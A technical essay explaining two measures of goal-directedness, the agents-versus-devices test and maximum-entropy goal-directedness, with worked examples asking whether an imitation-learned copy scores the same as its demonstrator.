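# Goal-directedness scores for imitation learners: does a copy score the same as its demonstrator?

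## What do these scores measure, and why do copies test them?

A goal-directedness score measures how well the pursuit of a goal explains what a system does. Two such measures, the agents-versus-devices test (2018) and maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG, 2024), are based on prediction. An observer assumes the system has some goal, predicts what a system pursuing that goal would probably do, and compares the prediction with what the system did. The score is high when this prediction is much more accurate than one that doesn't refer to a goal. Systems that learn by copying other systems are a difficult case for these measures.

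Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor with cheese at one end. It can smell which end the cheese is at, and on most runs it goes there. An experimenter records many runs and trains a program on them until a simulated mouse controlled by the program turns left and right just as the real one did. No one rewarded the program for reaching cheese; it only had to act as the mouse had acted. Most people would readily say that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese. Is the program trying to reach it too?

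Pairs like this exist in laboratories. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to make simulated bodies (a rat, a fruit fly, a mouse's arm, a stick insect and a worm) reproduce movements filmed in real animals. The simulated rat strayed from its reference movements by a median of about 10 millimetres, less than 5 percent of an adult rat's length. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* applies a similar method to mice reaching for water.

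In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) studied people collecting coins instead of animals collecting food. Five volunteers searched a virtual field, 160 metres on a side, that contained 325 coins, and collected about 244 on average in each eight-minute run. The team fitted a separate network to each of 50 recorded runs, and none of the networks matched the human results. Real copies can therefore fall well short of the original, so findings about perfect copies may not apply to the ones people actually build.

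### Policies, goals and demonstrators

A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse's policy might be to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever end the cheese is at. A policy describes only what a system does, so a brain and a printed table could have the same policy. A **trajectory** is the sequence of observations and actions in one run, for example "smelt cheese on the left, went left".

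A **utility function** represents a goal by assigning numbers to outcomes. One that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it represents the goal of getting cheese. It is a hypothesis about what the behaviour is for. A skilled mouse and a clumsy one could both be after the cheese and still have quite different policies, so the utility function alone doesn't determine behaviour. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want the cheese, or might want to stand at whichever end smells strongest, so its policy doesn't determine its utility function either.

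The **demonstrator** is the system whose behaviour supplies the training examples, here the mouse. The system that learns from them is an **imitation learner**, or copy for short. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called "the expert". The learner's job is to reproduce what the expert does, and generally not to do better.

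### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to make a copy is **behavioural cloning**, which treats imitation as supervised learning. Each training example pairs a situation with the action the demonstrator took in it, and the learner learns to predict the action from the situation. Cloning picks the policy, among those the learner could adopt, that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

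For example, suppose the mouse went towards the cheese in eight of ten recorded runs and away from it in the other two. A policy that goes towards the cheese with probability *p* produces these runs, in this order, with probability *p*⁸(1 − *p*)². The natural logarithm of this probability is −6.93 when *p* is 0.5 and −5.45 when *p* is 0.9. It peaks at −5.00 when *p* is 0.8, so cloning returns 0.8, the frequency in the recordings.

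In a longer task, the probability of a whole trajectory also depends on where it starts and where each action leads. For the coin foragers, Giammarino's team wrote it as the probability of the starting point, times the policy's probability for each action taken, times the probability of each resulting change of position. The network's settings affect only the policy's factors, so after taking logarithms the other terms can be dropped. Training then maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of ln π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy π gives to action *a* in situation *s*. *Imitation Learning* (2021), an earlier survey, gives the same rule with the sign reversed and an average in place of the sum, so that training minimises a loss.

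This procedure uses no utility function. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does assume that the expert acts optimally, so that the expert's action can be treated as the correct answer. That assumption matters to an engineer who wants a competent robot, but it doesn't change the fit, which reproduces the mouse's two wrong turns in ten along with the eight right ones.

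Cloning is also only one way to copy. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward, and they rewarded the network for matching the recorded movements.

### Scoring a prediction

Cloning maximises the quantity usually used to grade forecasts, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the **nat**, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a forecast gives a probability to each direction the mouse could turn next. Its grade is ln 0.8, or −0.22 nats, if it gave 0.8 to the actual turn, and −1.61 nats if it gave 0.2. The best possible grade is zero, for a forecast that was certain and right. Because the probabilities of successive turns multiply, the grades for those turns can be added. The grade also rewards honest forecasting, because on average no forecast can beat one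 that states the true probabilities.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced MEG, gives the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A forecaster who knows this probability scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, when the mouse goes towards the cheese and ln 0.2, or −1.61, when it doesn't, for an average of −0.50 nats. A forecaster who gives each direction a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, every time. Knowing the mouse's true probability therefore raises the average score by 0.19 nats per turn. In the table below, the rows for 0.5 and 0.8 follow the paper's example, and the others apply the same arithmetic to invented forecasts.

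| Forecast probability of "towards the cheese" | Average log-probability per turn (nats) | Extra loss compared with the true policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.64 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −∞ | ∞ |

The right-hand column is the **Kullback-Leibler divergence**, the average extra loss from forecasting with the wrong policy. If the system's true policy in some situation is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the divergence is the sum over actions of *p*(*a*) ln[*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two policies can change it. Forecasting 0.95 when the mouse's true probability is 0.8 adds 0.14 nats of loss, while forecasting 0.8 when the true probability is 0.95 adds 0.09. The divergence is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability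 to a turn the mouse sometimes makes.

When a copy is used to predict its demonstrator's actions, its average loss has two parts. The first is the loss that the demonstrator's own policy would incur, which is 0.50 nats a turn for this mouse because the mouse is somewhat unpredictable. The second is the divergence of the copy from the demonstrator. Training can't change the first part, so cloning lowers the loss by lowering the divergence, though with few recordings the copy may fit accidents of the sample instead. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) offers the divergence between the two systems' distributions of trajectories as one way to state how close a copy should come. The average loss covers only the situations that the demonstrator reaches, so it is unaffected by what the copy would do in a side passage that the mouse never entered.

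### From the intentional stance to a score

The link between predicting and having a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a strategy called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and, given its place in the world, what it ought to believe, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett counts anything as a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, and Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, adds that this holds "whatever its innards". The predictions need not be exact. In a typical chess position, the stance may narrow the many legal moves to half a dozen plausible ones. Observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but Dennett holds that whether it then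 succeeds is an objective fact.

A goal counts as evidence that a system is goal-directed only if it improves on a prediction made without it. Dennett's example of a lectern shows why. Suppose we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that it would and chose the belief and desire to fit, so they add no predictive power.

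Scores that fit a utility function calculate this comparison, but they differ in what they compare the goal with. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) introduced the agents-versus-devices test, which compares the goal with a mechanical rule that maps inputs to outputs, and reports the probability that the system is an agent and not a "device". One of the paper's informal examples is a falling stone. Somebody could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but they would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more simply. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with pure chance, a forecast that gives every available action the same probability, and report the goal's advantage in nats. On either comparison, assuming that the lectern has a desire doesn't improve the prediction. The rule "stay put" already predicts its behavior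 perfectly, and if staying put is the only thing it can do, a chance forecast also gives that action probability 1.

### The puzzle

Orseau and colleagues say that their probability is "based only on its behaviour", meaning the behaviour of the system under study. MEG uses the system's policy and needs access to the environment to try out other policies there, but it also requires nothing from inside the system. Neither calculation includes how the behaviour arose, whether from hunger and a long evolutionary history, as in the mouse, or from recordings, as in the program that copies it. If the program turns exactly as the mouse turns, its origin seems unable to affect its score.

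Yet many people think that a copy and a planner differ. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on arguments for AI risk, describes two hypothetical players of tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move (the minimax algorithm), and the other looks up its move in a giant table of every position. They play identically, but only the searcher seems goal-driven to the author, because it would adapt if the rules changed and the table would not. A note added to the essay is even closer to the case of the mouse. In it, the author does not count an agent as goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour because it is looking at another agent.

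Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even when it is entirely reactive. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play at a high level by reacting to the board, without any search ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal.

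Neither of the papers that introduced the two scores applies them to a trained copy. Orseau and colleagues chose the moves of an object in a toy grid themselves, and MacDermott and colleagues scored policies of known quality in a grid of 40 squares. To find out whether a copy must score the same as its demonstrator, one has to go back to the definitions. If it must, the next question is whether the intuition about copies is mistaken or the scores leave something out.

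## How does the agents-versus-devices test work?

The agents-versus-devices test calculates the probability that a system is an agent. It predicts the system's behaviour in two ways, once from possible goals and once from mechanical rules, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into that probability. The observer needs a record of the system's input and output at each of a series of steps. Both methods predict only the outputs and take the inputs as known.

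### Two weighted averages

Orseau and colleagues define a device as any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next output. "Go left when the smell comes from the left" is a device, and so is a table with a million entries. The observer doesn't know in advance which device to try, so they give each one a prior weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. They then work out how probable each device makes the recorded outputs and take the weighted average, which statisticians call a **mixture**. Its value, *D*, depends mostly on the devices that predict well and have a reasonable prior weight.

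The observer does the same with goals. Each candidate utility function has a prior weight and makes the recorded outputs more or less probable, and the weighted average is *G*. The observer also starts by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each, and assumes that nothing else could have produced the behaviour. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | trajectory) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

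Both averages are usually very small, so the paper reports them as negative log-likelihoods, −ln *G* and −ln *D*, in nats. A lower figure means a better prediction. If the agent's figure is lower by *x* nats, the odds in favour of "agent" are e^*x* to 1.

### From a goal to a prediction

To make predictions from a utility function, the observer must specify how a system with that goal would act. The observer uses a model of the environment to find the best actions at each step, meaning those with the highest expected total utility when later utility counts for somewhat less. A perfectly rational agent would always take one of these actions, but real agents make mistakes, so the test uses **ε-greedy** policies, which take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If *b* of the *A* available actions are best, each of them has probability (1 − ε)/*b*, and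 each of the others has probability ε/(*A* − *b*).

The observer doesn't know ε either. Suppose the system took a best action on *k* of *T* steps, and that there are only two actions, one of them best. For a fixed ε, the probability of the record is (1 − ε)^*k* ε^(*T* − *k*). The test averages this over every ε from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand, and the integral has a simple answer:

1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)],

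where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to arrange *k* best actions among *T* steps. In effect, the average makes each possible count, from 0 to *T*, equally probable and then divides that probability equally among the arrangements. With more actions, the formula also divides by *b* at each step where the system took a best action, and by *A* − *b* at each step where it didn't.

The mouse from the corridor can illustrate the arithmetic, though it is not an example from the paper. The mouse went towards the cheese in eight runs out of ten. On the hypothesis that it wants the cheese, the formula gives 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495, which is a score of 6.20 nats. A forecaster who already knew that ε was 0.2 would have scored 5.00 nats, so not knowing ε adds 1.20 nats.

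Suppose the cheese was on the left in five runs and on the right in the other five, and that the mouse went towards the cheese four times out of five in each case. A device that responds to the smell needs one probability for each side. Averaging over each probability gives 1/30 for each set of five runs, so *D* is 1/900, or 6.80 nats. If cheese is the only candidate goal, the probability of "agent" is 900/(900 + 495), or 0.65. If the observer adds a second, equally likely goal, "be at the left-hand end", *G* falls to 1/840 and the probability falls to 0.52 for the same behaviour, because the prior is now spread over two goals.

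More data raise the probability only slowly in this example. A hundred runs in the same proportions, with cheese again as the only goal, bring it to 0.84. The rise is slow because the device can reproduce the mouse's policy exactly, and its only disadvantage is having two numbers to learn where the agent has one. Strong evidence for agency requires behaviour that the goal predicts and that the available devices can't easily match.

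The count of best actions also leaves out how bad the other actions were, so a step that wastes a moment counts the same as a disastrous one. Because ε can be anything up to 1, a mouse with two choices that always runs away from the cheese gets exactly the same probability, under the goal of getting cheese, as one that always runs towards it. With four actions the two probabilities differ, because a system that never takes the best action could still be taking any of three others.

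### Four balloons in a grid

The paper's experiments use a simulated grid with walls and four fixed balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. The candidate goals are the four balloons, each with weight 1/4. For each balloon, the observer computes the best moves from every square, with a utility of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else.

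The devices have much less to work with. Their input is the kind of cell directly in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), and they also have the last move. That makes 24 possible contexts, and a deterministic device is a table with one move for each, so there are 4²⁴ such tables, more than 10¹⁴. The test lets devices make errors too, and averages over every set of move probabilities in each context. If the triangle has visited a context *n* times and made the moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times there, that context contributes a factor of

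3! × *n*₁! *n*₂! *n*₃! *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

to *D*. A context in which the triangle always does the same thing gives a relatively large factor, and one in which it does a bit of everything gives a small one.

The agent hypothesis includes the triangle's exact position, a map and the results of planning, whereas a device can't distinguish two empty corridors. A route that turns left in one corridor and right in another may therefore be easy to predict from a goal but hard to predict from any device on the list. Adding other devices, such as one that repeats whatever a demonstrator did, could change the result.

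| What the triangle did | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 26.09 | 43.33 | about 3 in 100 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

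The difference between the two scores gives the probability of "agent". For the run that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent's score is lower by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the odds are 944 to 1 in favour of "agent", a probability of 944/945, or 0.999.

The circling run shows how a device can earn a good score. A circle in open space needs only four rules, such as "after moving up, move right". Suppose the 25 steps use three of these rules six times each and the fourth seven times. By the formula above, six identical moves in one context contribute 1/84 and seven contribute 1/120, so −ln *D* is 18.08. The paper prints 18.01, but the posterior printed beside it also implies 18.08, so 18.01 is probably a misprint. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would score 34.66. The goals score 37.48, which is worse than guessing, because no goal involving a balloon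 explains the circling.

The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" easily describes wall-following, although this behavior seems more purposeful. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might want to describe the triangle as trying to avoid walls, but that isn't one of the four goals. The test therefore rejects the idea that the triangle wants a balloon, without comparing wall avoidance with the rule.

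The 66-step run is nearly twice as long as it needs to be, yet it favours "agent" by 11.49 nats, much more than the perfect run does. If every step moved the triangle one square closer to the balloon or one square further away, 51 steps went in the right direction and 15 in the wrong one. That is far from chance, and the devices can't explain the run well because its route is complicated. The probability of "agent" therefore measures how much evidence the record contains, rather than how competent a system is or how strongly it pursues its goal. A clumsy agent can score higher than a perfect one if its record is longer.

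When the triangle moves at random, the test gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but only because the goals predict the moves slightly worse than the devices do and the test has no third option. The result doesn't show that the test has found a mechanism. Guessing would score about 139 nats over 100 steps, slightly better than either hypothesis. For example, after moving down and finding an empty cell ahead, the triangle went up twice, down twice, left three times and right eight times. The devices score 20.82 nats on those fifteen moves, and guessing scores 20.79.

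The calculation uses only the moves a system made, so it can also mistake a device for an agent. For example, *Discovering Agents* describes a rock that is just right for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock could pass as an agent because it produces the best outcome by accident.

### Changing one's mind

People often set out for one thing and then decide they want another. If we assume a single fixed goal, such a trip looks very inefficient, because half of the steps lead away from where the person ends up. Orseau and colleagues recorded a run in which the triangle heads towards one balloon but turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. The devices score 64.49 nats on this run and the ordinary agent mixture scores 92.14, which would make the triangle almost certainly a device.

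To allow for changes of goal, the researchers used a **switching prior**, a technique from data compression. It covers every possible sequence of goals instead of a set of single goals. At step *t* it gives a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to switching goals and *t*/(*t* + 1) to keeping the current one, so a switch becomes less likely over time. The integral over ε doesn't combine well with this prior, so here they averaged over 50 evenly spaced values of ε.

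With switching allowed, the agent's figure falls from 92.14 to 30.30. The test now favours "agent" by 34.18 nats, whereas before it favoured "device" by 27.66. The same calculation gives a running probability for each goal. After the turn, the green balloon becomes clearly the most probable goal only once the triangle has passed the entrance to the middle corridor, because until then the route would also fit other balloons.

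Allowing goal switches adds only a small penalty when a system never changes its goal. The probability of not switching over *T* steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/(*T* + 1). The log-probability of the path therefore falls by at most ln(*T* + 1), or 4.6 nats for 100 steps. Each actual switch adds a similar penalty, plus a penalty for specifying the new goal. The total would be large for a system that switched at every step, which prevents the agent hypothesis from fitting every possible path by assuming frequent goal changes.

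Still, the verdict on the same path changed from almost certainly a device to almost certainly an agent because the observer changed their assumptions about what an agent can be like. I don't think this discredits the test, since it's reasonable to allow for changes of mind and the penalty for them is explicit.

 It does mean that a verdict of "device" holds only against the kinds of agent that the observer thought to include.

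### More goals, and a practical use

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a longer list of possible goals than the four balloons. They studied systems that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. One of their networks learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and when they moved the cheese, it still went to the corner. To define this kind of failure, they used the agents-versus-devices comparison to distinguish a system that capably pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working.

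A test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid in which every accessible square was an equally weighted possible goal. A triangle-like system that took the shortest path to the correct square scored 10.5 nats as an agent and 30.5 as a device, even when its start and goal kept changing. A system that took the shortest path to the old goal after the real one had moved scored 14.1 and 30, so it also counted as an agent. A third system knew only one memorised path and moved at random until it reached that path. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which makes the probability of "agent" about 0.07. Guessing for 50 steps would score 69.3, so here too "device" seems to mean little more than that no goal helped predict the moves.

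Langosco and colleagues generated these paths from simple rules and didn't run the test on the networks they had trained. They also warn that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments.

### How much should a device cost?

In a small grid, the observer can list the goals and devices and weight them equally. A general test needs a principled way to weight every possible device. Orseau and colleagues consider two such ways but use neither in the grid.

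One is the **Solomonoff prior**, which favours short descriptions. If the shortest program for a device in some programming language is ℓ bits long, the device's weight is 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. This prior covers every device that a computer could run, and it learns quickly. If one of those devices describes the system correctly, the mixture's total extra loss never exceeds the length of that device's shortest program, however long the record gets.

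The test has a limit because planners are computer programs too. Suppose a program of *c* bits can take any goal, work out the best actions and carry them out. Combining it with a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe gives a device of *c* + ℓ bits that behaves exactly like an agent with that goal. Every agent in *G* therefore has a matching device in *D* whose weight is smaller by a factor of 2^*c*, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^*c* to 1, even after a million steps of perfect goal pursuit.

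How much this matters depends on *c*. The straight run to the balloon produced odds of 944 to 1, or just under 10 bits, and a planner written in an ordinary programming language would take far more bits than that. But in a language with planning as a built-in command, *c* might be only a few bits, and then no behaviour could be strong evidence of a goal.

The **speed prior** also penalizes computing time. A device that contains a planner has to run it, which can take a very long time, so the device gets less weight and the cap on the evidence rises. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for its planning time, which creates the opposite problem. In the general version of the test, a utility function can assign value to any history of inputs and outputs, including one that consists of following a particular rule. The lectern from the previous section could be described as an agent that values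 staying put, and a thermostat as one that values switching on below 20 degrees. If every device has an agent version like this, and only the devices are penalized for computation, the test may start to favor the agent hypothesis for everything.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving goals less weight to compensate, for example 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They don't derive or test the factor of two. They also mention a prior that depends on the observer's own computing power and background knowledge, which fits the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. On this view, two observers can reason correctly from the same record and reach different probabilities.

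### A player that only reacts

The remark that AlphaGo's policy network invites a goal description, although it only reacts, is based on how long a device description would be. The layer sizes in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) imply that the version that played matches had about 3.9 million adjustable numbers. A device description would have to include them all or give a shorter way to produce the same moves.

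AlphaGo had two such networks, and Orseau and colleagues don't specify which one they mean. Silver and colleagues trained the first by behavioural cloning on about 30 million positions from games between people on an internet Go server. It predicted 57.0 percent of the human moves in positions it hadn't trained on. The second network started as a copy of the first and then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80 percent of its games against the first.

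So at least one of the networks that the remark could refer to, the first, was an imitation learner that nobody had rewarded for winning. Without any search, it was rated 1517 on the team's scale, well below the full program's 2890 but above the 1298 of Pachi, a strong open-source program that does search. An opponent would learn something useful about either network from the description "It wants to win", although it fits the second network's training much better.

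A good score requires a goal that is short and also predicts the moves. Winning at Go is a short goal, but how useful it would be for predicting moves, in nats, is unknown. To apply the ε-greedy formula, the observer would need to know which moves are best, and Go is too large for an exhaustive search, with around 250 legal moves in a position and around 150 moves in a game. A network trained on human moves would also regularly reproduce human mistakes, which an agent trying to win would make only by accident.

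## How does maximum-entropy goal-directedness work?

Unlike the agents-versus-devices test, MEG assumes that a system pursuing a goal makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It also doesn't need prior weights or a list of devices, because it compares predictions based on the goal with pure chance.

MacDermott and colleagues start from a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the mouse's case, the position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether it gets the cheese. The observer labels the mouse's movement a decision and adds a hypothetical utility function over the outcome.

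### Why the model is as random as possible

Skilled and clumsy systems can share a goal, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of success. For each attainable expected utility, they take the policy with the highest **entropy** among those that attain it, meaning the one whose actions are hardest to predict on average. This **soft-optimal policy** is their model of a system that pursues the goal with that much success.

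Maximum-entropy goal-directedness models the pursuit of a goal with the most random policy that achieves a given level of success. Suppose we know only that a mouse gets the cheese on 80 percent of runs and that the cheese is equally often at the left and right ends. The mouse might succeed with probability 0.8 on both sides, or it might always succeed on the left and succeed with probability 0.6 on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second 0.34. We use the first because choosing the second would mean assuming a difference between left and right that wanting cheese gives us no reason to expect.

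That extra claim is also risky. A forecaster who uses the even policy loses 0.50 nats per run on average, however the mouse's successes are divided between the two sides. A forecaster who uses the lopsided policy has an infinite loss if the mouse ever fails on the left. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result that the forecast with the highest entropy has the lowest expected loss when an adversary may choose the truth from everything consistent with the data. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the policy chosen this way as the "least biased explanation of the data".

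In tasks with many steps, the entropy has to be **causal**, meaning it counts only the randomness of each action given what the system knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of a whole trajectory also includes randomness in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous results.

### The score

For a system with policy π and a utility function *U*, the score is

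MEG(π, *U*) = max over *m* of E_π [ Σ ( ln *m*(*a*|*s*) − ln(1/*A*) ) ].

Here *m* ranges over the soft-optimal policies for *U*, *A* is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the decisions in one run. E_π is the average over what the system does. The observer tries a model for every level of success, keeps the one that predicts the system best, and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing.

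When there is a single decision, every soft-optimal policy has the form

*m*(*a*|*s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*,*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*,*a*′)),

where *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s* and the sum covers all the available actions. The **rationality parameter** β sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. At zero it is pure chance, and as β grows it comes to choose only the best actions. For example, suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and −1. With β at ln 2, their probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. An ε-greedy policy that chose the best action equally often would give each of the others 0.21.

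MacDermott and colleagues use utilities of +1 and −1 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The soft-optimal probability of going towards the cheese is then e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)). When β is ln 2, this is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches the mouse. MEG therefore equals the full advantage of knowing the mouse's true probability over assuming chance, which is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

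MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On that reading, one run of the 0.8 mouse provides 0.19 nats of evidence on average. Ten runs provide about 1.9 nats, or odds of roughly 7 to 1, for an observer who already knows β.

### Only expected utility counts

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the system sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the chosen action. If the observer has fixed the utility function, two systems with equal expected utility in the same MDP must receive the same MEG, however differently they act. The paper doesn't spell this out, but it follows from the formula. When we add up a soft-optimal model's log-probabilities over a run, the terms for later steps cancel on average, leaving β times the total utility minus a number that depends on β and the starting point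 but not on the system being scored.

The lopsided mouse, which never fails when the cheese is on the left and fails four times in ten when it is on the right, also scores 0.19. An observer who knew its actual policy would beat chance by 0.36 nats. The score is lower because MEG measures only how much the goal of getting cheese helps with prediction. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so the goal doesn't help predict its turns.

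Because of this cancellation, MEG equals the entropy of a uniformly random policy minus the entropy of the best-fitting model, which is the soft-optimal policy with the same expected utility as the system. The score is high when a policy must have low entropy to match the system's expected utility.

### What follows from the definition

Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, changes neither the preferences they represent nor MEG. After doubling, the most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 becomes the most random policy with an expected utility of 1.2, so the set of models stays the same and β halves.

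The score would depend on the scale of the utilities if the observer fixed β at 1, as is common when using maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the older method from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted MEG. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. With β fixed, a mouse that always reaches the cheese has an average log-probability of −0.13 under utilities of ±1 and −0.018 under ±2, so changing the units alone would make it look more goal-directed. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time would look less goal-directed, because its average falls from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than chance.

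MEG can't be negative, because one of the models (the one with β at zero) is chance, so the best model does at least as well as chance. It also can't exceed the sum of ln *A* over the decisions, because no log-probability is above zero. A system with four moves can score at most 1.39 nats per step, or 139 nats over 100 steps. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so a higher total in a longer task doesn't by itself mean that a system is more goal-directed.

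A system also scores zero for any utility that it can't affect. If every policy gives the same expected utility, the only model to test is one that chooses actions uniformly at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this with some strange cases, including a grid without cheese and a stone that supposedly craves cheese but can't move. They accept that MEG gives zero in the first case, but object that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is correct, but zero is the score that a hypothesis should get when it doesn't help predict behaviour.

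Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They think that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed may depend on how the observer draws the causal model. But if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, every policy has the same expected utility and the score is zero. The score could be positive only if the utility also depended on the route, which would be a different hypothesis about the goal.

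Scale invariance extends to negative multipliers, so a policy scores the same for a utility function as for its opposite. Avoiding cheese can therefore count as much towards the goal of getting cheese as finding it does. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be accidental. They also suggest a signed variant, which multiplies the score by −1 when the system does worse than chance. The table applies both versions to five mice. Only the rows for 0.8 and for the perfect mouse come from the paper.

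| What the mouse does | Best-fitting β | Expected utility | MEG (nats) | Signed MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | ∞ | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it with probability 0.8 | ln 2 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes towards it with probability 0.2 | −ln 2 | −0.6 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | −∞ | −1 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

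The scores match this closely because there are only two ways to go. At a junction with three branches and cheese down one of them, a mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 3, or 1.10. One that always avoids it scores only 0.41, because it can take either of the other two branches, and which one it takes can't be predicted from the goal.

### Computing the score

In a task with several steps, *Q* has to include what happens later. MacDermott and colleagues calculate it backwards from the last decision, by a procedure called **soft value iteration**. At the last step, *Q* is just the expected utility of each action. At every earlier step, it is the utility gained now plus the expected value of

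(1/β) ln Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*′,*a*′)),

where *s*′ is the next state and the sum covers the actions available there.

This expression is a softened maximum. When β is very large, it equals the value of the best next action. At lower values of β, it also increases with the number of good actions available. With β at ln 2, a square with two moves worth 1 each has a value of 2, compared with 1 for a square with only one such move. The most random policy goes to the first square more often because there are more ways to do well from there.

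To find the best β, the observer computes the model for some starting value and compares its expected utility with the system's. If the system does better, β is too low, and if it does worse, β is too high. Each step changes β by an amount proportional to the gap:

new β = β + α × (expected utility of the system − expected utility of the model),

where α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The gap is also the slope of the predictive accuracy. The accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

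For the 0.8 mouse, with α at 1 and β starting at 0, the model's expected utility is 0 and the mouse's is 0.6, so the first step raises β to 0.6. The model's expected utility is then 0.54, and the next two steps bring β to 0.66 and 0.68, approaching ln 2 (about 0.69). For a mouse that never misses, the gap between the two expected utilities never closes, so β grows without bound. The score still converges, and it is within 0.003 of its limit once β reaches 3.

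### When the goal is unknown

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know which one. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. The simplest way to define the class is to choose **target variables**, the features of the world that the system might care about, and include every utility function over them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, they count three possibilities: the mouse prefers to get it, prefers to miss it, or doesn't care. MEG treats opposite utilities alike, so the first two always give the same score. The signed variant doesn't change the highest score here, because a mouse that avoids the cheese gets a positive score for wanting to miss it.

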